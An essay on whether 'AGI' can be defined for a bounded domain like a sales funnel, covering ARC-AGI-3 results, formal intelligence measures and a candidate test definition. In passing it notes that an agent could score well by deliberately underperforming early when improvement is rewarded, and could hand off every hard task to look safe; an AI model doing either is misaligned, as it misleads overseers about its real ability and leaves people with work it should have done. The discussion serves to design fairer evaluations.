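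A fair comparison would give an agent and a new recruit the same manual for an unfamiliar product and count the conversations each needed to reach a set standard. Sales figures alone are too noisy for this. Distinguishing a conversion rate of 7% from one of 8% with reasonable confidence takes about 11,000 conversations at each rate, more than a recruit could complete while still new to the product. Expert graders could instead judge the quality of each conversation, which would require far fewer conversations.

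Learning speed is good evidence for a claim about generality, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every task it might meet. Some people still find Chollet's definition too restrictive. In a dialogue in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is everything people mean by the word. An employer may also care only about whether the agent can sell.

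### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known attempt to test this kind of learning is a set of video games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experimenting what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so general knowledge would help as little as possible.

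An AI that takes *a* actions on a level where the human baseline is *h* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², with *h*/*a* capped at 1.15. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they require the AI to combine what it learned earlier.

At launch, every leading model the foundation tested scored below 1%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's context management and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than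 the human baseline on 96% of levels and an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level.

Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October, followed in November by 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best models have reached human efficiency at learning these games. They may have done better than their scores suggest, because the human baseline is the median of only those people who completed a level. The foundation accepted a game if at least two of ten testers could finish it.

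ARC Prize nevertheless does not call Astra AGI. It said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize considers the real world far more complex and open-ended. These are good reasons, since its definition covers any skill a human can acquire and the benchmark tests only one family of skills. A buyer, for example, may change their mind halfway through a conversation or hide their real budget, and no rule in these games resembles that. ARC Prize is now looking at how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself.

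The benchmark also measures only part of what Chollet had in mind. It counts a model's actions in the game, but not its private reasoning or its enormous amount of prior training. People also bring decades of experience to the games, and that experience is hard to measure on the same scale as a model's training. Even so, a model that masters an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need is hard to describe as narrow.

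### The sales agent and its base model

A sales agent won't necessarily match its base model's success at these games, because its harness may forbid other tasks, lack the tools for them or clear the memory after each conversation. The version of the model also matters. In ARC Prize's results, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, so a company that chose a cheap model for its sales agent might be using one that learns such games very poorly.

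A harness can also make a system look more general than it is. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses partly reflect the human intelligence that went into them. Similarly, when a sales agent relies on a harness full of product documents and tested rules, its success inside the funnel may not extend beyond it.

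Burnell and colleagues still think it best to test the whole system, since companies often don't disclose its parts and people will use all of them together. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. It also seems unfair to call an agent narrow just because its prompt tells it to refuse requests outside its domain, since an insurance clerk doesn't become less intelligent when a manager tells them to discuss only insurance.

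This objection is partly right, because refusing a task is different from failing at it. A fair test would lift the ban on other tasks and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. If the agent could then plan a school timetable or learn an unfamiliar game, its narrowness would have come from a rule rather than a lack of ability. Morris and colleagues' grid supports this approach, since it rates what a system could do rather than what its owner lets it do. But if the agent needed new tools, new documents and a new prompt for each task, testers would in effect have built a series of different agents.

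Anthropic's *Project Deal* shows how easily one model can be used to run many agents. Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's answers went into a separate prompt for their agent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals without human approval. Claude could both interview and negotiate, but each agent only had to trade for one person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise expect agents built on the same model to have very different profiles, and recommend assessing each deployment regularly.

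The verdicts below are for an agent like Anthropic's buying agent, as deployed, and for the strongest base models of late 2026.

| Definition or scale | Deployed sales agent | Strongest base models |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Narrow; probably Competent at simple sales | At least Emerging AGI; Competent AGI is possible, but there is no agreed test |
| Autonomy (Morris and colleagues) | About level 4 for simple sales, lower where people approve its messages | No fixed level, since autonomy depends on the deployment |
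| Generality (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | G.2 | At least G.3, with a case for G.4 |
| Ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No score; selling by text exercises about half of the points | No published score; GPT-5 had 57% in 2025 |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | No score; a hard sale uses every faculty, but only for one kind of work | No published score |
| Efficient learning (*On the Measure of Intelligence*) | Little evidence, since people supply most improvements | Human level or better on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize does not count as proof of AGI |

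## Writing a definition of AGI for a bounded domain

Most published scales rate a deployed sales agent as narrow, however well it sells. Calling it AGI within its domain therefore requires a definition that measures how general the agent is inside that domain. No such definition is standard. In 2026 a consultancy and a chief executive each used "AGI" in roughly this sense, but neither gave enough detail to test the claim.

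### Forrester's "competent AGI" and Huang's "many tasks"

In August 2025, Forrester set out four stages of AGI. The first, "competent AGI", only has to be effective in one domain under close supervision. Forrester says it also carries out related tasks over several days, spots gaps in its own knowledge but can't reliably fill them, and uses memory and self-criticism to refine its work. In Forrester's *Are We Ready To Talk AGI Yet?*, "independent AGI" works across related domains with little oversight, "strategic AGI" runs long projects across several domains, and superintelligent AGI surpasses people at most intellectual work. Forrester expected the first stage between 2026 and 2030, and in September 2026 it declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached that stage.

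Forrester does not name the domain in which Astra is effective. Its main evidence comes from the ARC-AGI-3 video games, where Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing. That is good evidence that Astra can build tools, but it doesn't show that Astra is effective in any line of business. Forrester also gives no figure for "effective" or "close". Staff who read every email an AI system drafts and rewrite half of them are supervising it closely, but they might still call it effective because it saves them an hour a day.

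The first stage also conflicts with Forrester's general definition, which requires AGI to act autonomously and "across domains". A closely supervised system that works in one domain does neither. Forrester regards AGI as a trend rather than a destination, so it could reply that the first stage is only the start of the trend. But then reaching that stage shows only progress toward AGI, which doesn't support Forrester's announcement that "AGI is here".

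Jensen Huang's version is looser. On Nvidia's earnings call of 26 August 2026, an analyst asked how AGI and self-improving AI would affect demand for chips. Huang described agents that review their work after each run and update a file of skills for the next one. He then said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI" and called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point" (NVIDIA, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). TechSpot paraphrased the first remark as AGI for "certain tasks", which sounds more modest than "many".

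With either word, Huang didn't specify which tasks he meant, how well AI does them or whom he was comparing it with. A claim about a list of tasks can also be true without holding for the whole domain. An agent might do a hundred sales tasks well and fail at the next thing a customer asks for.

### Tasks, frequencies, performance and budget

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a set of tasks *T*, a task distribution *μ*, a measure of performance *Π* and a resource budget *B*. He writes AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*) for the claim that agent *A* is AGI relative to these four things.

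A task combines a situation with a way of scoring what happens in it. One sales task might be a buyer with 40 employees who asks which plan to choose, plus a grading sheet for the conversation. The task distribution gives how often each task occurs, and the performance measure turns each result into a number, usually between 0 and 1. The budget limits computing, memory, practice, time and tool use. Without a budget, an agent could count as competent at pricing questions even if each answer took a week and cost $1,000.

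The definition needs the task frequencies because almost every agent does some tasks better than others. An agent that can do one task but not another would qualify as AGI in a domain where only the first occurs, but not in one where only the second does. Majumdar concludes that nobody can say whether an agent is AGI without specifying what work it will be given.

The simplest summary of an agent's performance is its average score:

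*G* = E[performance] = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

E stands for the expected value over tasks drawn at random from the distribution. The first kind of task makes up a share *w*₁ of the work and the agent scores *s*₁ on it, and so on for the other kinds.

An average can hide a serious weakness, because high scores on common tasks make up for low scores on rare ones. Majumdar therefore also uses a tail version, the score that the agent reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of tasks:

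*G*(δ) = the largest θ for which P(performance ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

P stands for probability, and δ is the share of tasks on which the agent may score lower. With δ = 0.05, for example, the agent's worst 5% of tasks don't count.

### A worked example

The agent and all the figures in this example are invented. A software company's sales agent meets four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Score | Share × score |
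|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pricing questions | 60% | 0.98 | 0.588 |
| Plan advice | 25% | 0.95 | 0.238 |
| Security and legal questions | 10% | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Negotiated deals | 5% | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Average | | | 0.92 |

The agent's average score of 0.92 looks excellent, but lowering the tolerance δ by one percentage point can change its tail score from fairly strong to weak. The tail score is the lowest score included when we count kinds of task from the agent's best to its worst until they cover a share 1 − δ of the work. Pricing, plan advice and security questions cover exactly 95% of the work, and the lowest score among them is 0.80, so the tail score at δ = 0.05 is 0.80. At δ = 0.04, the tasks must cover 96% of the work, which brings in some negotiated deals and lowers the tail score to 0.30.

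The tail score also depends on what counts as one task, so anyone who publishes a tail score has to state what they counted. The calculation above treats each kind of question as one task. If each conversation is instead a separate task that succeeds or fails, and the scores are success rates, then about 8% of conversations fail. That is more than 5%, so the tail score at δ = 0.05 would be zero.

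The average score also depends on the mix of tasks. If the company starts selling to larger firms, and 20 percentage points of the work move from pricing questions to negotiated deals, the average falls by 0.20 × (0.98 − 0.30), or about 0.14, to 0.78, even though the agent handles each kind of task as well as before.

Majumdar proves that if an agent fails at any task, some change in the mix of tasks will make it fail his breadth condition, a minimum tail score. He says the change can be arbitrarily small, but his proof doesn't establish that. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of the work and the agent currently fails on none of it, the mix must shift by more than five percentage points to disqualify the agent. For the invented agent, a smaller shift is enough at δ = 0.05, because negotiated deals already make up the full 5% of work on which failure is tolerated. Moving one percentage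 point of the work from pricing to negotiation would cut its tail score from 0.80 to 0.30 but its average only from 0.92 to 0.91.

A company that fixes the task mix and the tolerance before the test can therefore measure how far its agent is from failing. If the mix could change without limit, the company could promise only the agent's lowest score on any kind of task, which here is 0.30.

### Universal intelligence in a smaller world

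Theorists of AI have long used weighted averages to define intelligence. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) recounts that Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions. They settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they expressed it as a formula:

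Υ(agent) = the sum, over all environments *e*, of 2^(−*K*(*e*)) × *V*(*e*)

*V*(*e*) is the agent's expected total reward in environment *e*, and *K*(*e*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is limited. Simple environments count for more, which favours agents that try simple explanations first. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

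The formula that defines universal intelligence also works for a bounded domain. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) points out that the set of environments can be smaller, for example a single domain of interest. For a sales agent, the sum could cover every kind of conversation with a buyer. AGI for a bounded domain would then be a high score on the same formula, applied to a smaller set of environments. This is probably the best theoretical argument that the phrase isn't a contradiction.

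However, the weights would suit a sales funnel badly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 or fewer. A pricing question with one right answer is much simpler to describe than a negotiation with a buyer who hides their budget. If the negotiation took 20 more bits, it would count for about a millionth as much as the pricing question, even if it brought in most of the revenue. Also, no program can calculate *K* for every environment.

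Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, avoids this problem by letting the user weight each goal and environment. He wanted a measure for people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised. If the weights come from a company's own records, his "pragmatic general intelligence" is essentially Majumdar's average score.

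Goertzel also proposed an "efficient" version that divides an agent's results by the computing it uses. Schaul and colleagues consider this kind of measure seriously flawed, because an agent can exploit it by acting very fast and at random. For example, a sales agent that scores 0.95 at 6 cents a conversation gets about 16 points per dollar, while one that sends everybody the same sentence and scores 0.02 at a tenth of a cent gets 20. A fixed budget, as in Majumdar's framework, prevents the cheap but useless agent from winning.

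Goertzel's measure of breadth has a similar flaw, because an agent can appear broader by getting worse at its most common task. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) defines breadth as the entropy of an agent's successes, which is highest when they are spread evenly over different situations. If all tasks require the same resources, the invented sales agent has a breadth of 1.32 bits. If its score on pricing questions, its most common task, fell by half, its breadth would rise to 1.55 bits because its successes would be less concentrated in pricing.

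### Even success up to a given difficulty

A better measure of breadth takes the difficulty of tasks into account. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, call an agent fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. They illustrate this with two invented agents that both average 0.625 over six sets of problems. One has similar scores on every set, so it appears more general, but it fails every problem of one type, including the easy ones. The other is more general by their measure, because it does consistently well on easy problems and its performance drops sharply on harder ones.

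To calculate it, they plot the agent's average performance ψ(*h*) at each difficulty *h*. The area under this curve, Ψ, is the agent's capability. They then calculate how far the successes spread beyond a perfect step, in which the agent succeeds at everything up to one point and at nothing after it:

spread = √(2*M* − Ψ²), where *M* is the area under the curve of *h* × ψ(*h*)

Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so a perfect step has infinite generality.

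Suppose the table lists the invented agent's four kinds of task from easiest to hardest, and each covers one unit of difficulty. The agent's capability is 0.98 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.30 = 3.03, and its generality is 1.16. If its scores on plan advice and negotiated deals were swapped, to 0.30 and 0.95, its capability would still be 3.03, but its generality would fall to 0.55. The second agent might impress an audience with a difficult negotiation, but it would be less general because it would fail at an easier task.

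Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found real cases of this pattern when they compared 48 people with 12 computer systems on puzzles that involve finding the missing letter in a series. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed such progressions but failed on simple series that didn't. A sales agent with a detailed script for one complicated product could have the same weakness.

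The measure supports one reading of "early AGI", since an agent that could do every simple sales task and no hard ones would be general at a low level. But the result depends on how testers rate difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the most capable was a neural network by one measure of difficulty and a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, by another. Rating a sales task as hard because the agent fails at it would be circular, since any agent would then look general. A company could instead rate each task by the share of its experienced salespeople who fail at it, and set these ratings before testing the agent.

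### What the scores leave out

All these scores require someone to list the tasks first, but much of the case for calling an agent general depends on how it handles tasks that nobody listed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet distinguishes robustness, the ability to handle new examples of known tasks, from flexibility, the ability to handle a broad category of tasks without further human intervention, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. He describes flexibility as human-level ability in a single broad domain, such as driving or household work. People who call a sales agent AGI in its domain need to show something very close to this, though Chollet reserves the word "generality" for something wider.

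Chollet also distinguishes what is new to the system from what is new to both the system and its developer, so an answer the developer prepared in advance shows little flexibility. A practical sign of narrowness, from *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), is that people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure the system when its context changes a little. The SaaStr agent that kept selling tickets to a past conference shows this weakness, because only the date had changed.

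Majumdar's full definition has nine conditions, several of which cover these gaps. The sales examples are illustrations.

| Condition | What it requires | Example in a sales funnel |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | A minimum score on all but a share δ of tasks | The agent handles security questions as well as prices |
| Adaptivity | Competence after limited practice within a task | It learns a buyer's purchasing rules during the talks |
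| Transfer | Better results on fresh tasks after experience of others | Selling one plan improves its selling of another |
| Composition | Success at two tasks together if it can do each alone | It quotes a price that depends on a security requirement |
| Robustness | Little loss when a task changes slightly | It understands a rambling or misspelt question |
| Autonomy | Success from a general goal, without new programming for each task | It works from "find each customer the right plan" |
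| Tool use | Better results with tools than without | It makes fewer errors with the quoting tool |
| Calibration | Confidence that matches the actual success rate | It closes about 70% of the deals to which it gives a 70% chance |
| Constraints | Competence without breaking the rules | It wins sales without unauthorised discounts |

Not all nine conditions belong in a definition for sales. The condition on tool use would disqualify an agent that did equally well without its tools, which seems perverse. Calibration and constraints matter more in sales than in many other domains, because an agent that overestimates itself may make a promise the company has to honour.

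Majumdar wrote the framework to show that absolute claims about AGI are undefined, not to defend AGI for one domain. He warns that calling a system a "universal problem solver" for a restricted set of tasks may just rename competence within a bounded domain.

### The precedent of driving automation

Engineers faced a similar problem with self-driving cars, since a car might drive itself well in one sunny city and fail in snow. SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), separates how much of the driving a system does from where and in what conditions it can do it. The standard sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), according to the roles of the person, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle.

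The operational design domain of a driving automation feature is the place and conditions engineers design it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a particular neighbourhood in good weather. ANSI's *SAE J 3016 2018 driving automation* (2018) gives geography, traffic, speed and types of road as possible limits.

At level 3, the system does all the driving inside its domain, but a person has to be ready to take over. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the system must prompt that person to intervene in good time when it is about to leave its domain or part of the system fails. At level 4, the system doesn't depend on a person responding. Level 5 removes the domain restriction, though Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, which uses an older wording, still limits it to conditions a human driver could manage.

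Level 4 is a good model for AGI in a bounded domain, and level 5 for AGI without the restriction. Level 4 shows that engineers can define full automation inside a stated boundary. The comparison also helps us judge Anthropic's buying agent, which passes complex deals to sales reps. If its domain is the sale of standard plans, a complex deal lies outside the domain, and the hand-off resembles a level 4 car declining a trip to another city. If its domain is Anthropic's whole sales funnel, the agent is asking for help inside its domain and falls short of level 4. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second fits the claim that the agent runs the funnel.

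Engineers working on automated driving also had to decide which kinds of human help each level allows. The 2021 revision by SAE and the International Organization for Standardization clarified the difference between levels 3 and 4 and defined terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Sales companies have no equivalent vocabulary, so a company may call its agent autonomous even when staff watch every conversation.

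J3016 assigns levels by the role that a system's designers intend for it, not by how well it drives. If a sales definition assigned levels only by intended role, a company could declare its agent level 4 by stating that intention in a design document. The definition therefore also needs measured performance scores.

### A candidate definition for a sales funnel

The candidate definition below is for an invented company that sells business software. It combines Majumdar's scores, Chollet's idea of flexibility and the boundary rules of J3016. The numbers are examples, and a real company would base them on its own experienced salespeople's scores on the same tasks. An agent has AGI for this company's sales funnel if it meets all six requirements.

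| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Domain | The tasks are all those that arose in the company's sales over the past year, from first enquiry to payment, including those that people handled. Testers fix the list and the frequencies before the test. |
| Thresholds | Independent graders score each kind of task from 0 to 1. The agent averages at least 0.90 and has a tail score of at least 0.80 at δ = 0.02. It breaks a binding rule in fewer than 1% of conversations and stays within a fixed budget of time and money. |
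| Unfamiliar cases | Outsiders write new cases after the developers have frozen the agent. The agent averages at least 0.80 on them, with no change to its prompt, tools or documents. |
| Learning | The agent and new human recruits receive the same manual for a new product and the same number of practice conversations. The agent then does at least as well as the median recruit, and still does so a week later. |
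| Permitted human help | People may give the approvals that the company would also require for a human salesperson. A task counts as failed if anyone corrects, rewrites or completes the agent's work. |
| Behaviour at the boundary | The agent recognises requests outside the domain and passes them on with a full record. It leaves the buyer in a safe position if nobody responds. Handing off a task inside the domain counts as failing it. |

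The rule about the domain stops a company from improving its score by removing hard tasks. If the invented company dropped negotiated deals from its list, its agent's average would rise from 0.92 to 0.95 even though the agent had not improved. The company could still make an honest claim about a smaller domain, such as standard plans, but it would have to name that domain each time.

On the full list, the agent passes the average threshold but fails the tail threshold, because its tail score at δ = 0.02 is 0.30. To pass, it would have to raise its score on negotiated deals to 0.80. Testers should sample each kind of task separately, because a random sample can miss the rare ones. A kind of task that makes up 1% of the work has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 random conversations. Serious rule-breaking is also hard to rule out with a small test. If the agent breaks no serious rules in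 300 random conversations, testers can be only about 95% confident that it breaks them in fewer than 1% of all conversations.

The unfamiliar cases should include small changes to ordinary tasks and situations with no close precedent. For example, a buyer might ask to pay in a currency the company has never accepted. The outsiders must keep their cases secret until the test, since developers who saw them could write the answers into the harness. They also need to try the cases on experienced salespeople, because an agent shouldn't fail for missing something that no competent person would work out.

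The learning requirement adapts a method that Schaul and colleagues proposed for games. They split each test into a learning phase, whose results don't count, and an evaluation phase. Counting every attempt would give an agent a reason to avoid useful experiments, and rewarding improvement would let it score well by doing badly on purpose at the start. Schaul and colleagues let the agent decide when to stop learning, but the candidate definition fixes the number of practice conversations so that the comparison with human recruits is fair. The second test, a week later, excludes agents that lose what they learned when a session ends, a weakness that Forrester observed in Astra's work on the games.

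The rule on human help lets the agent ask for permission when a salesperson would also need it. If every seller at the company needs a manager's signature for a discount above 20%, the agent may ask for one too. But if a colleague has to work out what discount to offer, the colleague has done the difficult part of the task. If an engineer rewrites the prompt between conversations halfway through the test, the testers should start again, because they would otherwise be combining the scores of two different agents.

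An agent can fail at the boundary by handing off anything difficult, which makes it look safe while people do the hard work. The definition therefore counts unnecessary hand-offs as failures. An agent can also fail by attempting everything and promising what the company can't deliver, which the limit on rule-breaking penalises. The agent also needs a safe fallback for times when no person is available. If a buyer asks for an unusual contract at three in the morning, the agent can record the request, make no commitment and tell the buyer when to expect an answer.

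## Checking whether the bounded definition is a good one

The candidate definition of AGI for a sales funnel is detailed enough to test, but its name could still mislead people, or it could serve no purpose. Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), judges working definitions by four criteria: closeness to common usage, a sharp boundary, fruitfulness and simplicity. He took them from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who used them in 1950 to choose a definition of probability. As *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out, Carnap held that a proposed definition can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory than another. Judging the candidate therefore means comparing it with other ways of describing the same agents.

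### Wang's four criteria

The bounded definition does worst on closeness to common usage. According to Wang, "general" implies a contrast with "special purpose" AI, and many AGI researchers believe the two differ in kind. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes AGI as having "a general scope" and generalising well across various goals and contexts. Someone who hears that a company has AGI will probably expect the AI to help with a tax return as well as a sale.

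A working definition can depart from common usage, and A General Theory of Intelligence's *Working Definition* quotes Carnap as permitting "considerable differences", provided that the new concept fits most cases in which people used the old one. The bounded definition fails even that test, because most people who write about AGI mean a system without a domain limit. Some software companies call a good product AGI, but Wang thinks a definition can ignore the commercial habit of calling something "intelligent" when it is merely better or more powerful, and the same applies to "AGI".

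The candidate definition does well on sharpness. It fixes the tasks, pass marks and permitted human help before the test, so two teams of testers should usually reach the same verdict. They might still disagree about whether a human salesperson would have needed a manager's approval for a particular discount.

Certification also has a mathematical limit. Majumdar argues that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent meets his definition of AGI, even with the tasks and budget fixed. His argument rests on Rice's theorem: no general procedure can read a program's code and always tell whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. An auditor therefore can't certify a sales agent just by inspecting its software, but can still test it on a sample of conversations and report a margin of error, which is how the candidate works.

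Fruitfulness is harder to judge. Wang says that scientists discourage new concepts that contribute nothing unique. The candidate definition could help a company compare two agents. It also gives the company a prediction to test, that an agent that passes should need less preparation for the next new product than one that fails. But these benefits come from the six requirements, so the company would still get them if it called the test a "sales agent standard". The name "AGI" would add something only if passing also indicated what the agent could do outside sales.

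The candidate definition isn't simple either. It has six requirements and several numerical thresholds, whereas Sequoia's fits in a short phrase. This is a minor drawback, because Carnap ranked simplicity below the other three criteria. The requirements can also serve as a test of the main idea, which fits in one sentence: an agent has AGI for a domain if it handles everything that arises there, including what nobody foresaw, about as well as an experienced person with the same help.

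Wang accepts that the criteria conflict and that researchers will weigh them differently. A company choosing between two agents may care mostly about sharpness. In public debate, closeness to common usage matters more, because most readers will see the term "AGI" but not the requirements.

### The charge of contradiction

If "general" means "not limited to a domain", then "AGI for a bounded domain" contradicts itself. The best reply is that human intelligence is limited too, as Pennachin and Goertzel pointed out. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who is good at chess only compared with other people, since ordinary computers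 play far better.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have disputed this view. They argue that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They also say the critics confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

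Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right, the reply isn't enough to defend bounded AGI. It shows that "general" can't mean "unlimited", but some limits are much tighter than others. A person who sells insurance can also cook dinner, comfort a friend and learn to drive, while the deployed sales agent can do none of these. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves conclude that people should stop calling human intelligence general, rather than extend the word to narrower systems.

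A better defence is that ordinary language already uses "general" within a single field. A general practitioner, for example, is general only within medicine. "AGI for software sales" could work in the same way, so the phrase is coherent. But unlike "general practitioner", which patients already understand, "AGI" has no settled meaning within sales, and headline writers can easily shorten the phrase to "AGI".

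Wang's definition of intelligence supports the objection. He defines it as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, and he requires an intelligent system to be open to tasks of any content. He rejects the strategy of accepting only tasks the system can already do, which is the strategy of a sales agent that hands off everything outside its domain. The agent's defenders could point out that Wang asks only that a system handle unfamiliar jobs "reasonably", and that passing a legal question to a lawyer is often reasonable. That is true of a single question, but an agent that never attempts anything outside sales never learns to do it.

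### The chess engine

Wang argues that a definition of intelligence that covers too much becomes "vacant and trivial". The bounded definition has this problem if it allows any domain, however small, because Deep Blue would then count as AGI for chess and a pocket calculator as AGI for arithmetic.

The learning requirement in the candidate definition excludes some of these cases. Suppose tournament organizers add a rule that lets pawns move backwards. A human player could read the rule and start playing, but an engineer would have to reprogram Deep Blue. If the domain is chess under the standard rules, though, the rules never change, so there is no such learning to test.

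The definition therefore needs a seventh requirement, that the domain keep producing new kinds of task. A task should count as a new kind only if it calls for knowledge or an action that no earlier task required. Most long chess games reach a position that nobody has seen before, but by this standard chess has no new kinds of task, because its rules fix the goal and every legal move in advance. Selling can produce them, such as when a buyer asks for a contract term that the company has never offered.

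A company can use the Good–Turing rule from statistics to estimate how open-ended its domain is. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of cases. If a company received 12,000 enquiries last year and 240 kinds of request appeared only once, about 2% of the next enquiries should be of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts its enquiries, so outsiders should do the sorting.

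This addition also helps with the question of how narrow a domain can be before "AGI" loses its meaning. A shop that sells one brand of mattress at a fixed price might get almost no new kinds of enquiry. An agent could handle every enquiry perfectly, and "reliable mattress-selling agent" would describe it fully. But there is no natural percentage of new enquiries that makes a domain open-ended enough, so any cut-off would be a convention.

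### Leaks across the boundary

Selling can require knowledge from other fields. A hospital may ask whether it can lawfully store patient records abroad, an engineer may ask whether the software works with a fifteen-year-old database, and a nervous manager may need reassurance more than information. If a sales agent has to know law, engineering and psychology, its domain seems to have no boundary, and a definition that relies on one fails.

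Writing the boundary down as hand-off rules keeps it from moving whenever the agent finds something difficult. One workable rule lets the agent hand off only what the company would expect a good human salesperson to hand off. The salesperson should know which country the data is stored in, but should send a question about German contract law to the legal team.

Hand-off rules can't remove every need for knowledge from outside sales, because an agent has to know something about law to recognise a legal question. Suppose a buyer asks to sign in January but date the contract in December, so that the cost falls in last year's budget. It looks like a request about paperwork, but agreeing could help the buyer falsify their accounts. If 4% of 10,000 enquiries contain a question that belongs with a specialist, and the agent recognises 95% of them, it will still answer 20 that it should have passed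 on. Hand-offs help less with psychology, because an agent can't refer a buyer to a colleague every time it needs to work out what the buyer is worried about.

These leaks weaken the boundary, but they partly support the idea that selling requires breadth. An agent that passes the candidate's test on a varied set of buyers must know a little about many subjects and recognize when it doesn't know enough. That is more than Deep Blue needed for chess, but it doesn't show that the agent could practise law or design a database.

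### Gaming the boundary

A company that wants to advertise AGI can choose a domain its agent already handles well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, raises the same objection to definitions that count performance on many tasks as AGI, because the result is only as general as the set of tasks, and whoever claims AGI often chooses the tasks.

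The candidate's rule about the domain stops a company from deleting hard tasks from its sales records, but the company can still change those records by changing its customers. The invented agent failed the tail test because it scored low on negotiated deals, which made up 5% of its work. The test tolerates low scores on 2% of the work. If the company stops advertising to large firms and negotiated deals fall to 2%, the tail score rises from 0.30 to 0.80 and the agent passes that test without having changed.

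Outsiders could prevent this by setting the task distribution. For example, a standards body could pool a year of enquiries from twenty software companies and publish how often each type occurs before anyone enters an agent. The results would be comparable between vendors, but less useful to a company with unusual customers. That company could run a second test on its own records and report both results.

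Outsiders may have their own interests. A testing firm paid by vendors has a reason to keep them happy, and a committee of large vendors might choose tasks that suit their products. It helps to publish who chose the tasks, who paid them and how others can challenge the choice.

### Rival names

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. The researchers think it is better to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks than to test its skills one by one, because a list of skills would never be complete.

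They defend specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best on every possible problem. They add that training a model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each one, since the tasks share its limited capacity. They conclude that different AIs should handle tasks as unrelated as folding proteins and folding laundry. The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because it covers all possible problems, including endless meaningless ones. Useful tasks often share structure, so learning to follow an argument in one field may help a model do so in another.

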